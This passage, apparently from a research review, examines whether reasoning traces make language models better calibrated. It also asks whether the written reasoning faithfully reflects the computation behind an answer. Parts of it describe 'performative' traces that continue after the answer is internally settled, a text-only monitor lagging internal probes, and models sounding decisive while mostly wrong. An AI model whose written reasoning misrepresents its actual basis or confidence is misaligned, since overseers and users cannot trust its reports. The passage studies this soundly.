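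On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's average confidence after reasoning stayed close to what it had stated from the question alone, rising by 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 when it was wrong. Larger changes in both directions may have partly cancelled out in these averages.

### Uncertainty that computation can remove

About 42% of numbers near 8,051 that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, so a model that has ruled out only those factors would be well calibrated if it gave 42% confidence that 8,051 is prime. Trying further factors eventually shows that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and the model's confidence should then drop to zero. The initial uncertainty was epistemic, but computation resolved it without new data, because the number itself contained everything needed for the answer.

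A reasoning trace gives a model more computation, so it can remove uncertainty of this kind. It helps much less with a question like the year in which Augustus De Morgan published an encyclopaedia article on the trochoidal curve. If the model never learned the year, it can only use the trace to recall related facts, such as when the encyclopaedia came out. Reasoning should therefore improve answers in mathematics far more than answers about isolated facts.

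Reasoning could still make a model's confidence more accurate on factual questions, even when it doesn't improve the answer. If a reasoning trace brings up three years that seem equally plausible, the model has no better answer than before, but it has a good reason to lower its confidence.

### Better calibration with a trace

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found better calibration on both kinds of question. They compared six reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Every model had to reason step by step, assess its confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

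That count needs correcting because the tables in the 2025 preprint give two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, identical figures in every column for all six sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. It also includes a comparison in which the reasoning model had the worse (higher) ECE, 0.105 against 0.094. With the duplicated figures counted once, the reasoning models were better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC together in 26 of 30 comparisons. The error doesn't overturn the result. In a separate test that used only verbal labels, where Qwen3 has its own figures, its ECE on trivia was 0.079 with thinking and 0.169 without.

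Higher accuracy can't explain the improvement in calibration on factual questions. On trivia, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 73% right and its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 72%, but their expected calibration errors (ECE, where lower is better) were 0.042 and 0.129. Their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, differed much less (0.782 and 0.769). The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels, so the reasoning model's main advantage was using more of the scale.

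To find out what in the trace mattered, Yoon and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, edit the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then asked R1-Distill for an answer and a confidence based on the edited version. They also tried cutting off the final assessment of confidence and leaving out the trace altogether. These are the results on trivia:

| Trace | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
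| Original | 73% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 73% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 70% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives from the trace hurt calibration most, leaving it slightly worse than with no trace at all. The remaining text was a one-sided case for the answer, which would make the model more confident whether it weighed the arguments or only continued in the same tone.

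Removing the hedging phrases, by contrast, made the model's calibration worse but improved its discrimination. The model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and mostly reserved 95% for right answers. Apparently the hedges helped set the general level of confidence, while other parts of the trace helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

Yoon and colleagues also stopped the traces after each tenth of their length and asked the model for its confidence. Calibration improved fairly steadily along the trace in reasoning models but showed no consistent trend in ordinary models. However, ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three example traces from a reasoning model. On trivia, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The effect therefore does not require special training, although the examples may have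 taught the models a more hesitant style as well as a better procedure.

### Forced reasoning against repeated sampling

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether a long reasoning trace can serve the same purpose as sampling many answers. They used one model, DeepSeek R1-32B (also called R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), and 270 questions, mostly on facts and mathematics. They controlled the trace's length by cutting it off at a token limit and adding "Wait" whenever it would have ended early. For comparison, they sampled ten short answers without a trace, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy.

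| Signal | Average tokens | Facts: right answers | Facts: AUROC | Mathematics: right answers | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no trace | 15 | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200-token trace | 223 | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Entropy of ten samples | 218 | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, a short reasoning trace hardly changed accuracy but made stated confidence almost as informative as the ten samples. On mathematics, the samples still separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, but only a quarter of the answers selected from them were right. The AUROC figures are not strictly comparable, because each method is scored on its own answers and so on different errors.

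AUROC measures only discrimination, although Podolak and Verma often describe these results as improved calibration. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the model was right 63% of the time and stated about 95% confidence for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. The reasoning helped the model rank its answers, but its average confidence was still around 89%, or 26 percentage points above its accuracy.

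### More confidence without more accuracy

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) concludes that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply, but its detailed results are more mixed. For this part of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini were run at three levels of reasoning on five benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, which contains obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more.

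In a separate analysis of questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning level, going from the lowest to the highest level raised ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, so ECE equals average confidence, and any increase in confidence counts as worse calibration. The selection also excludes every question that the model answered correctly with deeper reasoning.

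More reasoning can improve a model's calibration overall while making it worse on the questions the model still gets wrong. In an invented example, a model gets 50 of 100 questions right with little reasoning and 65 right with a lot, while its average confidence rises from 80% to 86%, so its overconfidence falls from 30 to 21 points. On the 35 questions it gets wrong both times, however, its confidence could have risen from 75% to 82%. Both results matter to users, but only the overall one applies when they don't yet know whether an answer is correct.

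The effect of reasoning on confidence also depends on what the model reasons about. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it for a new confidence in the answer. When the prompt told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. A neutral prompt made average calibration slightly worse. The improvement doesn't by itself show that the copies found real flaws, because the models started out overconfident and lowering every confidence by the same amount could also have reduced expected calibration error.

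*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that overconfidence grows through "hypothesis lock-in". The model settles on an answer in its first few sentences. Each later sentence depends on the earlier ones and tends to agree with them, so the trace becomes more consistent and confidence rises whether or not the first guess was right. This could explain why all ten traces in the earlier example ended at 99%.

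They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, using prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last column can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the distance between average confidence and average accuracy:

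$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{average accuracy}\bigr|$$

The figure for heavy reasoning must be at least 0.245, not 0.015. The other columns show that overconfidence fell by half between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, because accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while confidence stayed near its maximum. A model that always kept its first guess could not have improved this way. Only 42% of the responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence, so even the columns that make sense are weak evidence.

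The evidence of harm is stronger for questions that have no definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports that models recognised such questions 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% of the time when told to reason longest. The same instructions made almost no difference on control questions. More computation can't settle a question that has no definite answer, but a longer trace gives the model more opportunity to produce an argument for a particular answer.

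### Why the results conflict

Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because two studies reached opposite results with the same pair, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The first two rows of this table come from Yoon and colleagues, and the last four come from *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025).

| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, reasoning model | ECE, ordinary model | ECE, reasoning model |
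|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 72% | 73% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | 52% | 49% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35% | 36% | 0.438 | 0.483 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5% | 7% | 0.623 | 0.702 |
| GPQA (science) | 39% | 63% | 0.411 | 0.217 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 10% | 66% | 0.752 | 0.240 |

On factual questions, the reasoning model was better calibrated where it got about half or more right, and worse where it got fewer right. Difficulty probably accounts for part of this. Yoon and colleagues found that the model rarely gave a confidence below 55%. If that is also true on SimpleQA, where it gets 7% right, its ECE there must be at least about 0.48, even if it has good reasons for doubt.

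The format in which a model reports its confidence also affects the results. Yoon and colleagues used ten labelled confidence levels, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead, the reasoning model was no longer better calibrated than the ordinary model on NonambigQA (ECE of 0.380 against 0.374), but it was still better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.770 against 0.672).

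Zeng and colleagues also let the models decline to answer and measured calibration only on the questions they attempted. On the two factual sets, the ordinary model declined 2,492 times and the reasoning model 76 times, so the ordinary model's score leaves out many questions it identified as too hard. On questions that both attempted, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.591 for the ordinary model and 0.640 for the reasoning model, so the difference in calibration is not entirely due to which questions each model attempted. Declining is also a sign that a model can identify questions it can't answer, and the reasoning model declined far less often.

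On mathematics, the large fall in ECE is little evidence of better self-assessment, because higher accuracy alone could produce a similar fall. A model that stated 90% confidence for every answer would have had an ECE of about 0.80 at the ordinary model's accuracy and 0.24 at the reasoning model's, close to the figures that Zeng and colleagues measured. AUROC, which is more informative here, rose from 0.695 to 0.813, so the reasoning model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

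Larger models may do better on obscure facts. Zeng and colleagues found that expected calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.324 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1's accuracy was only 8 percentage points higher, which is too little to account for the improvement in calibration.

The studies also compare different amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared long traces with short ones or none, and Podolak and Verma saw large gains from the first few hundred tokens. Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in models that were already reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue past where they would have stopped, calibration did not reliably improve. The results are consistent with reasoning helping mainly because the model considers alternatives at all, and with the benefit no longer growing once the model has run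 out of new ones.

All these studies measured stated confidence. Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers can produce the opposite error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, by this measure, base models that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics.

### Trace length as a signal

The length of a reasoning trace is a confidence signal that doesn't require asking the model how confident it is. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for a right one on four benchmarks, though the two distributions overlapped considerably. Question difficulty alone would produce this pattern, since harder questions take longer to reason through and lead to more errors.

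Comparing attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) does this for two small DeepSeek models, with ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other. Wrong attempts may be longer because the model keeps running into contradictions, or because it repeats itself until it reaches the token limit.

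It is less clear whether length becomes informative only through reasoning training. Althoubi reports that Devic and colleagues (2026) found that length separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models but only 0.56 to 0.60 in base models, and that they attributed the difference to reasoning training. Althoubi obtained similar figures on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended mathematics, however, length was about equally informative with reasoning on and off, and the model where it was most informative had no reasoning training. Althoubi concludes that answer format explains the difference better than reasoning training does.

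Models' stated confidence also partly follows the length of their reasoning. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that both accuracy and stated confidence fell as traces got longer, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Confidence may have fallen because the models reacted to difficulties in the argument, or because they had learned to associate long deliberation with doubt. *U-Space* tried to isolate length by extending traces without adding information that should change the model's certainty. The uncertainty estimates still changed, rising or falling depending on how they combined the values for individual tokens. For instance, a sum grows with every added sentence, while an average falls if the added sentences are easy to predict.

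A model's growing certainty during a reasoning trace doesn't show that its answer is correct. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, the entropy of the next-token probabilities fell in a similar way along traces that ended in right and wrong answers. However, the detailed course of the fall did predict correctness on mathematical and logical problems.

### Weighing alternatives or counting them

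Improvement along a trace partly supports the reasoning interpretation because it shows that stated confidence depends on what the model has written about the specific question, not only on the type of question. In the editing experiment, the alternatives in the trace mattered more than the remarks about confidence. If a model does weigh considerations, we would expect to see it do so in those alternatives.

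But a reasoning trace that mentions alternatives also resembles repeated sampling. A model that writes "Cambridge", then "or maybe London", then "Cambridge" again has produced three samples in one text, and its confidence could just reflect how often each city came up. Podolak and Verma suggest that stated confidence may be "merely a statistic of the alternatives surfaced during reasoning". If so, the distributional interpretation would explain the improvement, since a longer trace would reveal more of the answer distribution.

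Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's reasoning traces to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in each trace and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. The entropy of these estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence (0.851). They infer that DeepSeek cannot access any confidence beyond what the trace reveals.

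An outsider can recover a signal from the trace, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek got its confidence from the trace. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often ranked the answers differently and may have reflected partly different information. Without any trace, DeepSeek's stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions, better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues also found that an internal state just after the answer influenced Gemma's stated confidence when the model had written no trace.

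The sum over traces is compatible with both interpretations, because the 60% for A is a statistic of the learned distribution even if every trace behind it weighs the evidence carefully. The interpretations make different predictions about a misconception that the model repeats in every sample. Counting alternatives can't expose the misconception because no alternative comes up, but weighing arguments can if a trace identifies a conflict between the answer and something else the model learned. Wrong answers that recur in every sample are therefore the best place to look for weighing. A second test would compare two traces that mention the same alternatives equally often, only one of which contains a decisive objection to the final answer. If the model weighs arguments, its confidence should be lower after the trace with the objection, whereas counting would produce the same confidence after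 both.

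## Whether the written reasoning justifies the final confidence

Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital. It writes that Sydney is the largest city but parliament sits in Canberra, then answers "Canberra" with 95% confidence. A reader who trusts the 95% because of this argument assumes that the argument led to the answer, that confidence rose because the location of parliament is a good reason, and that the firm wording matches how sure the model is internally. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. For instance, the model might have settled on Canberra before writing anything and still have described its certainty accurately.

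### Traces and the computation behind the answer

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information that the model relied on to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) expresses this as a path from the prompt $P$ through the trace $C$ to the answer $A$. In unfaithful reasoning, information also takes a shortcut from prompt to answer. Without a shortcut,

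$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

which means that someone who has read the trace couldn't predict the answer any better by also reading the question.

A faithful trace can still be an invalid argument. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but an accurate description of that method would be faithful and still invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) therefore treats the correctness of an answer and the validity of its derivation as separate questions.

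*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked when the final answer becomes detectable inside two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, and harder science questions from GPQA. The researchers used three methods to predict the model's final answer at successive points in each reasoning trace. A probe read the internal states up to that point. Forced answering cut the trace short and made the model choose. A monitor, a second language model, read only the text and could reply that the text didn't yet point to an answer.

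On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. To compare the two sets, the researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. In DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the two sets was much weaker in GPT-OSS, where the difference was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

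Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in writing when it is already confident internally. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option over 90% from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1's trace went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe was about 90% confident in an answer that was right for Python 2, but the probe's answer changed when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

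But a probe may detect an answer before the model has settled on it. A person who checks a strong hunch three times would leave the same record if the hunch was usually right. The model is really checking its answer, rather than performing a check, only if a failed check would have changed the answer.

Backtracking might be a sign of real checking. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues say that these events occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts, but they were still about half as common in the confident traces as in the others. Difficult questions could also cause both the lower confidence and the backtracking. The timing within traces was inconsistent.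 On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider shortly after an internal shift, but this didn't hold on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS the changes in the text tended to come before the internal shifts.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step they checked whether the model internally gave the right answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks matched on 61.9% of steps. This measure is crude because a trace that lists every option has already mentioned the right one. In a more direct test, they replaced text written after the internal signal had stopped changing. Accuracy stayed almost the same (a change of –0.002), so much of that text evidently made no difference to the answer.

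### Changing a step in the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a flawed step changes the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For example, they changed a number in a calculation or inserted a confident claim that a wrong option was right. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, over 21,238 continuations:

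| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mathematics problems had altered numbers or operations and the others had false statements in words. So Jia and Mu also altered numbers in multi-step arithmetic from the hardest set, and 64.5% of those continuations ended in a wrong answer. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. But on the same kind of arithmetic, false statements in words caused wrong answers only about a fifth of the time, so the kind of error clearly matters there too.

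A convincing reasoning trace is little reason for extra confidence on easy questions, because the model would usually have given the same answer after a flawed trace. The trace has more influence on the answer when the question is hard, so an error in it is also more likely to affect the answer.

On easy questions, the model may have ignored the errors or corrected them silently, and the results don't show which. When Jia and Mu had another language model classify the continuations that still reached the right answer, it labeled between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions.

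These experiments measured answers, but text in a trace that doesn't affect the answer can still affect the stated confidence. In Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, removing the alternatives from reasoning traces for trivia questions left accuracy unchanged but made calibration much worse.

### Confidence that rises without a reason

Some of the text that raises confidence contains no argument. In an experiment described in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked a model that answers questions about images to reason and answer again several times, keeping its earlier reasoning and answers in the conversation. After a single round, the probability the model assigned to its answer rose almost to 1, although accuracy didn't improve. In ordinary reasoning traces, the model also tended to be more confident in an answer that the trace mentioned more often, even when the answer was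 wrong.

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) examines which phrases in reasoning traces predict confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option after the trace. Confidence tended to be higher when traces included "maybe" or "perhaps" and lower when they included phrases about checking for mistakes. The researchers then told seven models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and calibration error fell in six and stayed the same in one.

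They take this as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence, but telling the models to use the same phrases also reduced calibration error in five of the seven. If the phrases inflated confidence, adding them should have made overconfidence worse. The experiment shows that an instruction about style can change a model's confidence, but not that these particular phrases cause overconfidence.

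### When a change of mind should be unpredictable

Probability theory gives a test of whether confidence changes for good reasons. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 40% chance and is about to see a satellite image that will move her estimate to either 70% or 20%. If her 40% is reasonable, the move to 70% must have a 40% chance, because $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. If she expected her estimate to average 50% after seeing the image, it should already be 50%.

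This is the martingale property. The expected value of a rational reasoner's later belief equals the present belief:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{\text{after}} \mid b_{\text{before}}] = b_{\text{before}}$$

The forecaster knows that her estimate will probably fall, but the possible rise is larger, so the average change is zero. The common summary of this principle, that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of the next change of mind, is therefore slightly too strong.

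Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the property to learning from examples in a prompt. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a coin, 35 of them heads, and gives heads a 70% chance on the next flip. If it then invents 100 further flips, it learns nothing new about the coin. Across many invented sequences, heads should therefore be as common on the hundredth flip as on the first:

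$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

Here $z_{1:n}$ are the observed flips, and $k$ is any number of flips ahead.

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 on coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and short records of symptoms and disease. Given 50 observed flips, the models mostly behaved as a Bayesian model would when generating 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. They deviated from this behavior more often when generating 100. In the main test with numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 changed its predictions on average just from reading its own output, which a Bayesian model would not do. Both models tested on the medical records did the same. Falck and colleagues call this effect "introspective hallucinations".

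Invented flips can also reveal epistemic uncertainty, which here is uncertainty about the coin's bias. If the share of heads varies widely from one long invented sequence to another, this uncertainty is high. The variation should shrink at a known rate as the model is given more real flips. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few real flips. But the variation measures epistemic uncertainty properly only if the martingale property holds.

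The models in this study are old and wrote no reasoning traces. The result is still relevant because a trace is also text that a model generates and then relies on.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested the property on reasoning traces. They fitted a straight line to the changes in belief:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\, b_{\text{before}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

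The slope $M$ is the score, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part of each change that the line doesn't explain. If the martingale property holds, $M$ should be close to zero in a large sample. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Take four questions on which a model starts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and ends at 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The changes are –0.10, –0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, with an average of zero. The starting beliefs average 0.5, so they deviate from it by –0.3, –0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The slope is the sum of the products of changes and deviations, divided by the sum of the squared deviations:

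$$M = \frac{0.030 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.030}{0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09} = \frac{0.07}{0.20} = 0.35$$

He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference had accepted a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves, under three kinds of system prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for the opinions.

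These scores are for a single reasoning step, so small ones can add up. If a score of 0.037 applied at each of ten steps, the gap between beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 would grow from 0.20 to about 0.29. With debate, though, 12 of the 18 scores on the forecasting questions were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

The three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning all came from a prompt that told the models to argue only for their existing belief. That prompt should have produced the highest scores, and its scores were in fact slightly higher on average.

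He and colleagues measured belief by having GPT-4o read each trace "as an independent third-party observer" and give a probability after every step. Its first probability was its own belief before reading any of the reasoning. The score may therefore reflect how one-sided traces persuade a reader, rather than how the reasoning model's own confidence changes. Other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, but that doesn't show that any of them recovered the reasoning model's confidence. Random errors in the starting beliefs would tend to lower the score, so they can't explain why so many scores are positive.

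### What a positive score can mean

Standard Bayesian theory describes learning from evidence and assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would never change its confidence just by thinking, but a model has good reason to change its confidence when it factors 8,051. One could treat the result of a calculation as evidence the reasoner hasn't seen. A predictable change in confidence would then be a fault again, but only if the model could have predicted it without doing the calculation.

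A positive score can also occur when reasoning corrects initial underconfidence. In the example with four questions, suppose each stands for many similar ones, and the events happen 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% of the time. The final beliefs are calibrated, and the first ones were too close to 50%. Reasoning lowers the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.159. If the events instead happen 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the first beliefs were calibrated, and reasoning raises the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.206. The Martingale Score is 0.35 in both cases.

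More generally, a model whose final beliefs are right on average for every starting belief has a score of

$$M = s - 1$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line that relates how often the events happen to the starting beliefs. In the underconfident case $s$ is 1.35, so 0.35 is exactly the score the model should have. Researchers could estimate $s$ for forecasting questions and compare it with $M$. For disputed opinions there is no agreed record of which ones were right, so a positive score there can't distinguish entrenchment from a justified correction.

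A score of zero does not show that a model reasons well either. A model that never changes its confidence scores zero, even if its trace contains a decisive objection. A model that adds ten percentage points to every belief also scores zero because the constant $\beta_0$ absorbs the change, even though the change is predictable.

The best evidence that positive scores reflect real entrenchment is that, on forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. He and colleagues didn't find this relation for the papers. On the forecasting questions, a score of 0.04 with step-by-step reasoning corresponded to forecasts slightly worse than saying 50% every time. If the models had mainly been correcting underconfidence, higher scores should have gone with better forecasts. Beliefs still moved slightly towards the truth on average, so entrenchment didn't cancel all the benefit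 of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason, was clearly less prone to entrenchment than the others.

### Decisive wording and internal uncertainty

A model can also be unsure internally and still write as if it were certain. Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed in 2024 to measure the gap between how decisive a statement sounds and how confident the model is in it. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, extend this to each step $s_i$ of a reasoning trace:

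$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

Here $D$ is decisiveness, which another language model rates from 0 to 1, and $C$ is internal confidence. If "It's probably Canberra" has a decisiveness of 0.7 and the model's internal confidence is 0.9, the step scores 0.8. The score doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, so a model that is certain of a falsehood and states it firmly gets a perfect score.

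Internal confidence has no agreed measure, so the study used three. RCC combines the probabilities of the tokens in a step with links between the network's hidden states, and carries part of the result over to the next step. DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours its leading candidates for each next token. The third method samples ten continuations from the same point and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

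The study covered seven models and five datasets. These are the averages for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters:

| Questions | Right answers | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| LegalBench (law) | 76% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 64% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
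| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 6% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The model sounded as decisive on the expert questions, where it got 6% right, as on the legal ones, where it got 76% right. This is partly because decisiveness is averaged over steps, and a long argument with a wrong conclusion can contain many correct steps. Still, someone who judged the expert answers by the tone of the reasoning would get almost no warning that nearly all of them were wrong. The three internal measures of confidence were no better a guide on these questions, since they roughly matched the wording and were also far above 6%.

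The three measures also disagree about the same traces. On the mathematics problems, the wording was too decisive according to RCC and resampling but not decisive enough according to DeepConf. Some of this disagreement comes from an arbitrary scale, because the researchers divided the raw DeepConf value by 8 and capped it at 1. Dividing by 10 would have lowered the DeepConf score from 0.91 to about 0.73 and reversed the result. But the scale can't explain why the model's confidence on law was its lowest according to DeepConf and its highest according to resampling.

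Similarly, the overall faithfulness scores are hard to interpret because internal confidence often varied little between traces. If it always lay between 0.6 and 0.9, a model that wrote every sentence with a decisiveness of 0.75 would score at least 0.85 without expressing any differences in confidence. Gani and colleagues describe the actual scores, which lay between 0.65 and 0.79 for this model and the larger QwQ-32B, as moderate. Rank correlations are more informative. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with resampling.

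Training on reasoning traces can change a model's wording without a matching change in its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the fine-tuned model hesitated and corrected itself more in writing, and decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Both measures of internal confidence rose, RCC from 0.84 to 0.89 and DeepConf from 0.74 to 0.79. This suggests that the model had learned DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style, as the distributional interpretation would predict. Prompts that asked models to express their uncertainty accurately left faithfulness almost unchanged on average.

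### What "perhaps" means to a model

Models might use hedging words differently from people but still use them consistently. If "perhaps" always meant 80% confidence in one model, users could learn to read it that way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by how rarely further samples contradicted it, then averaged that confidence across the sentences containing each hedging phrase.

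Within a dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. When the researchers used averages from one dataset on another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so "perhaps" may express a different confidence in an answer about law than in an answer about trivia. The small errors within a dataset are less impressive than they look because the averages for different phrases were close together. If every phrase goes with a confidence near 0.8, predicting 0.8 each time will rarely be far off.

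Most models seemed to rank hedging phrases in a similar order across datasets largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall in the small Qwen3-1.7B. So for most models, whether an answer contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. The study covered answers, not reasoning traces, where a hedge may apply to an idea that the model later rejects.

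### When a trace supports the confidence

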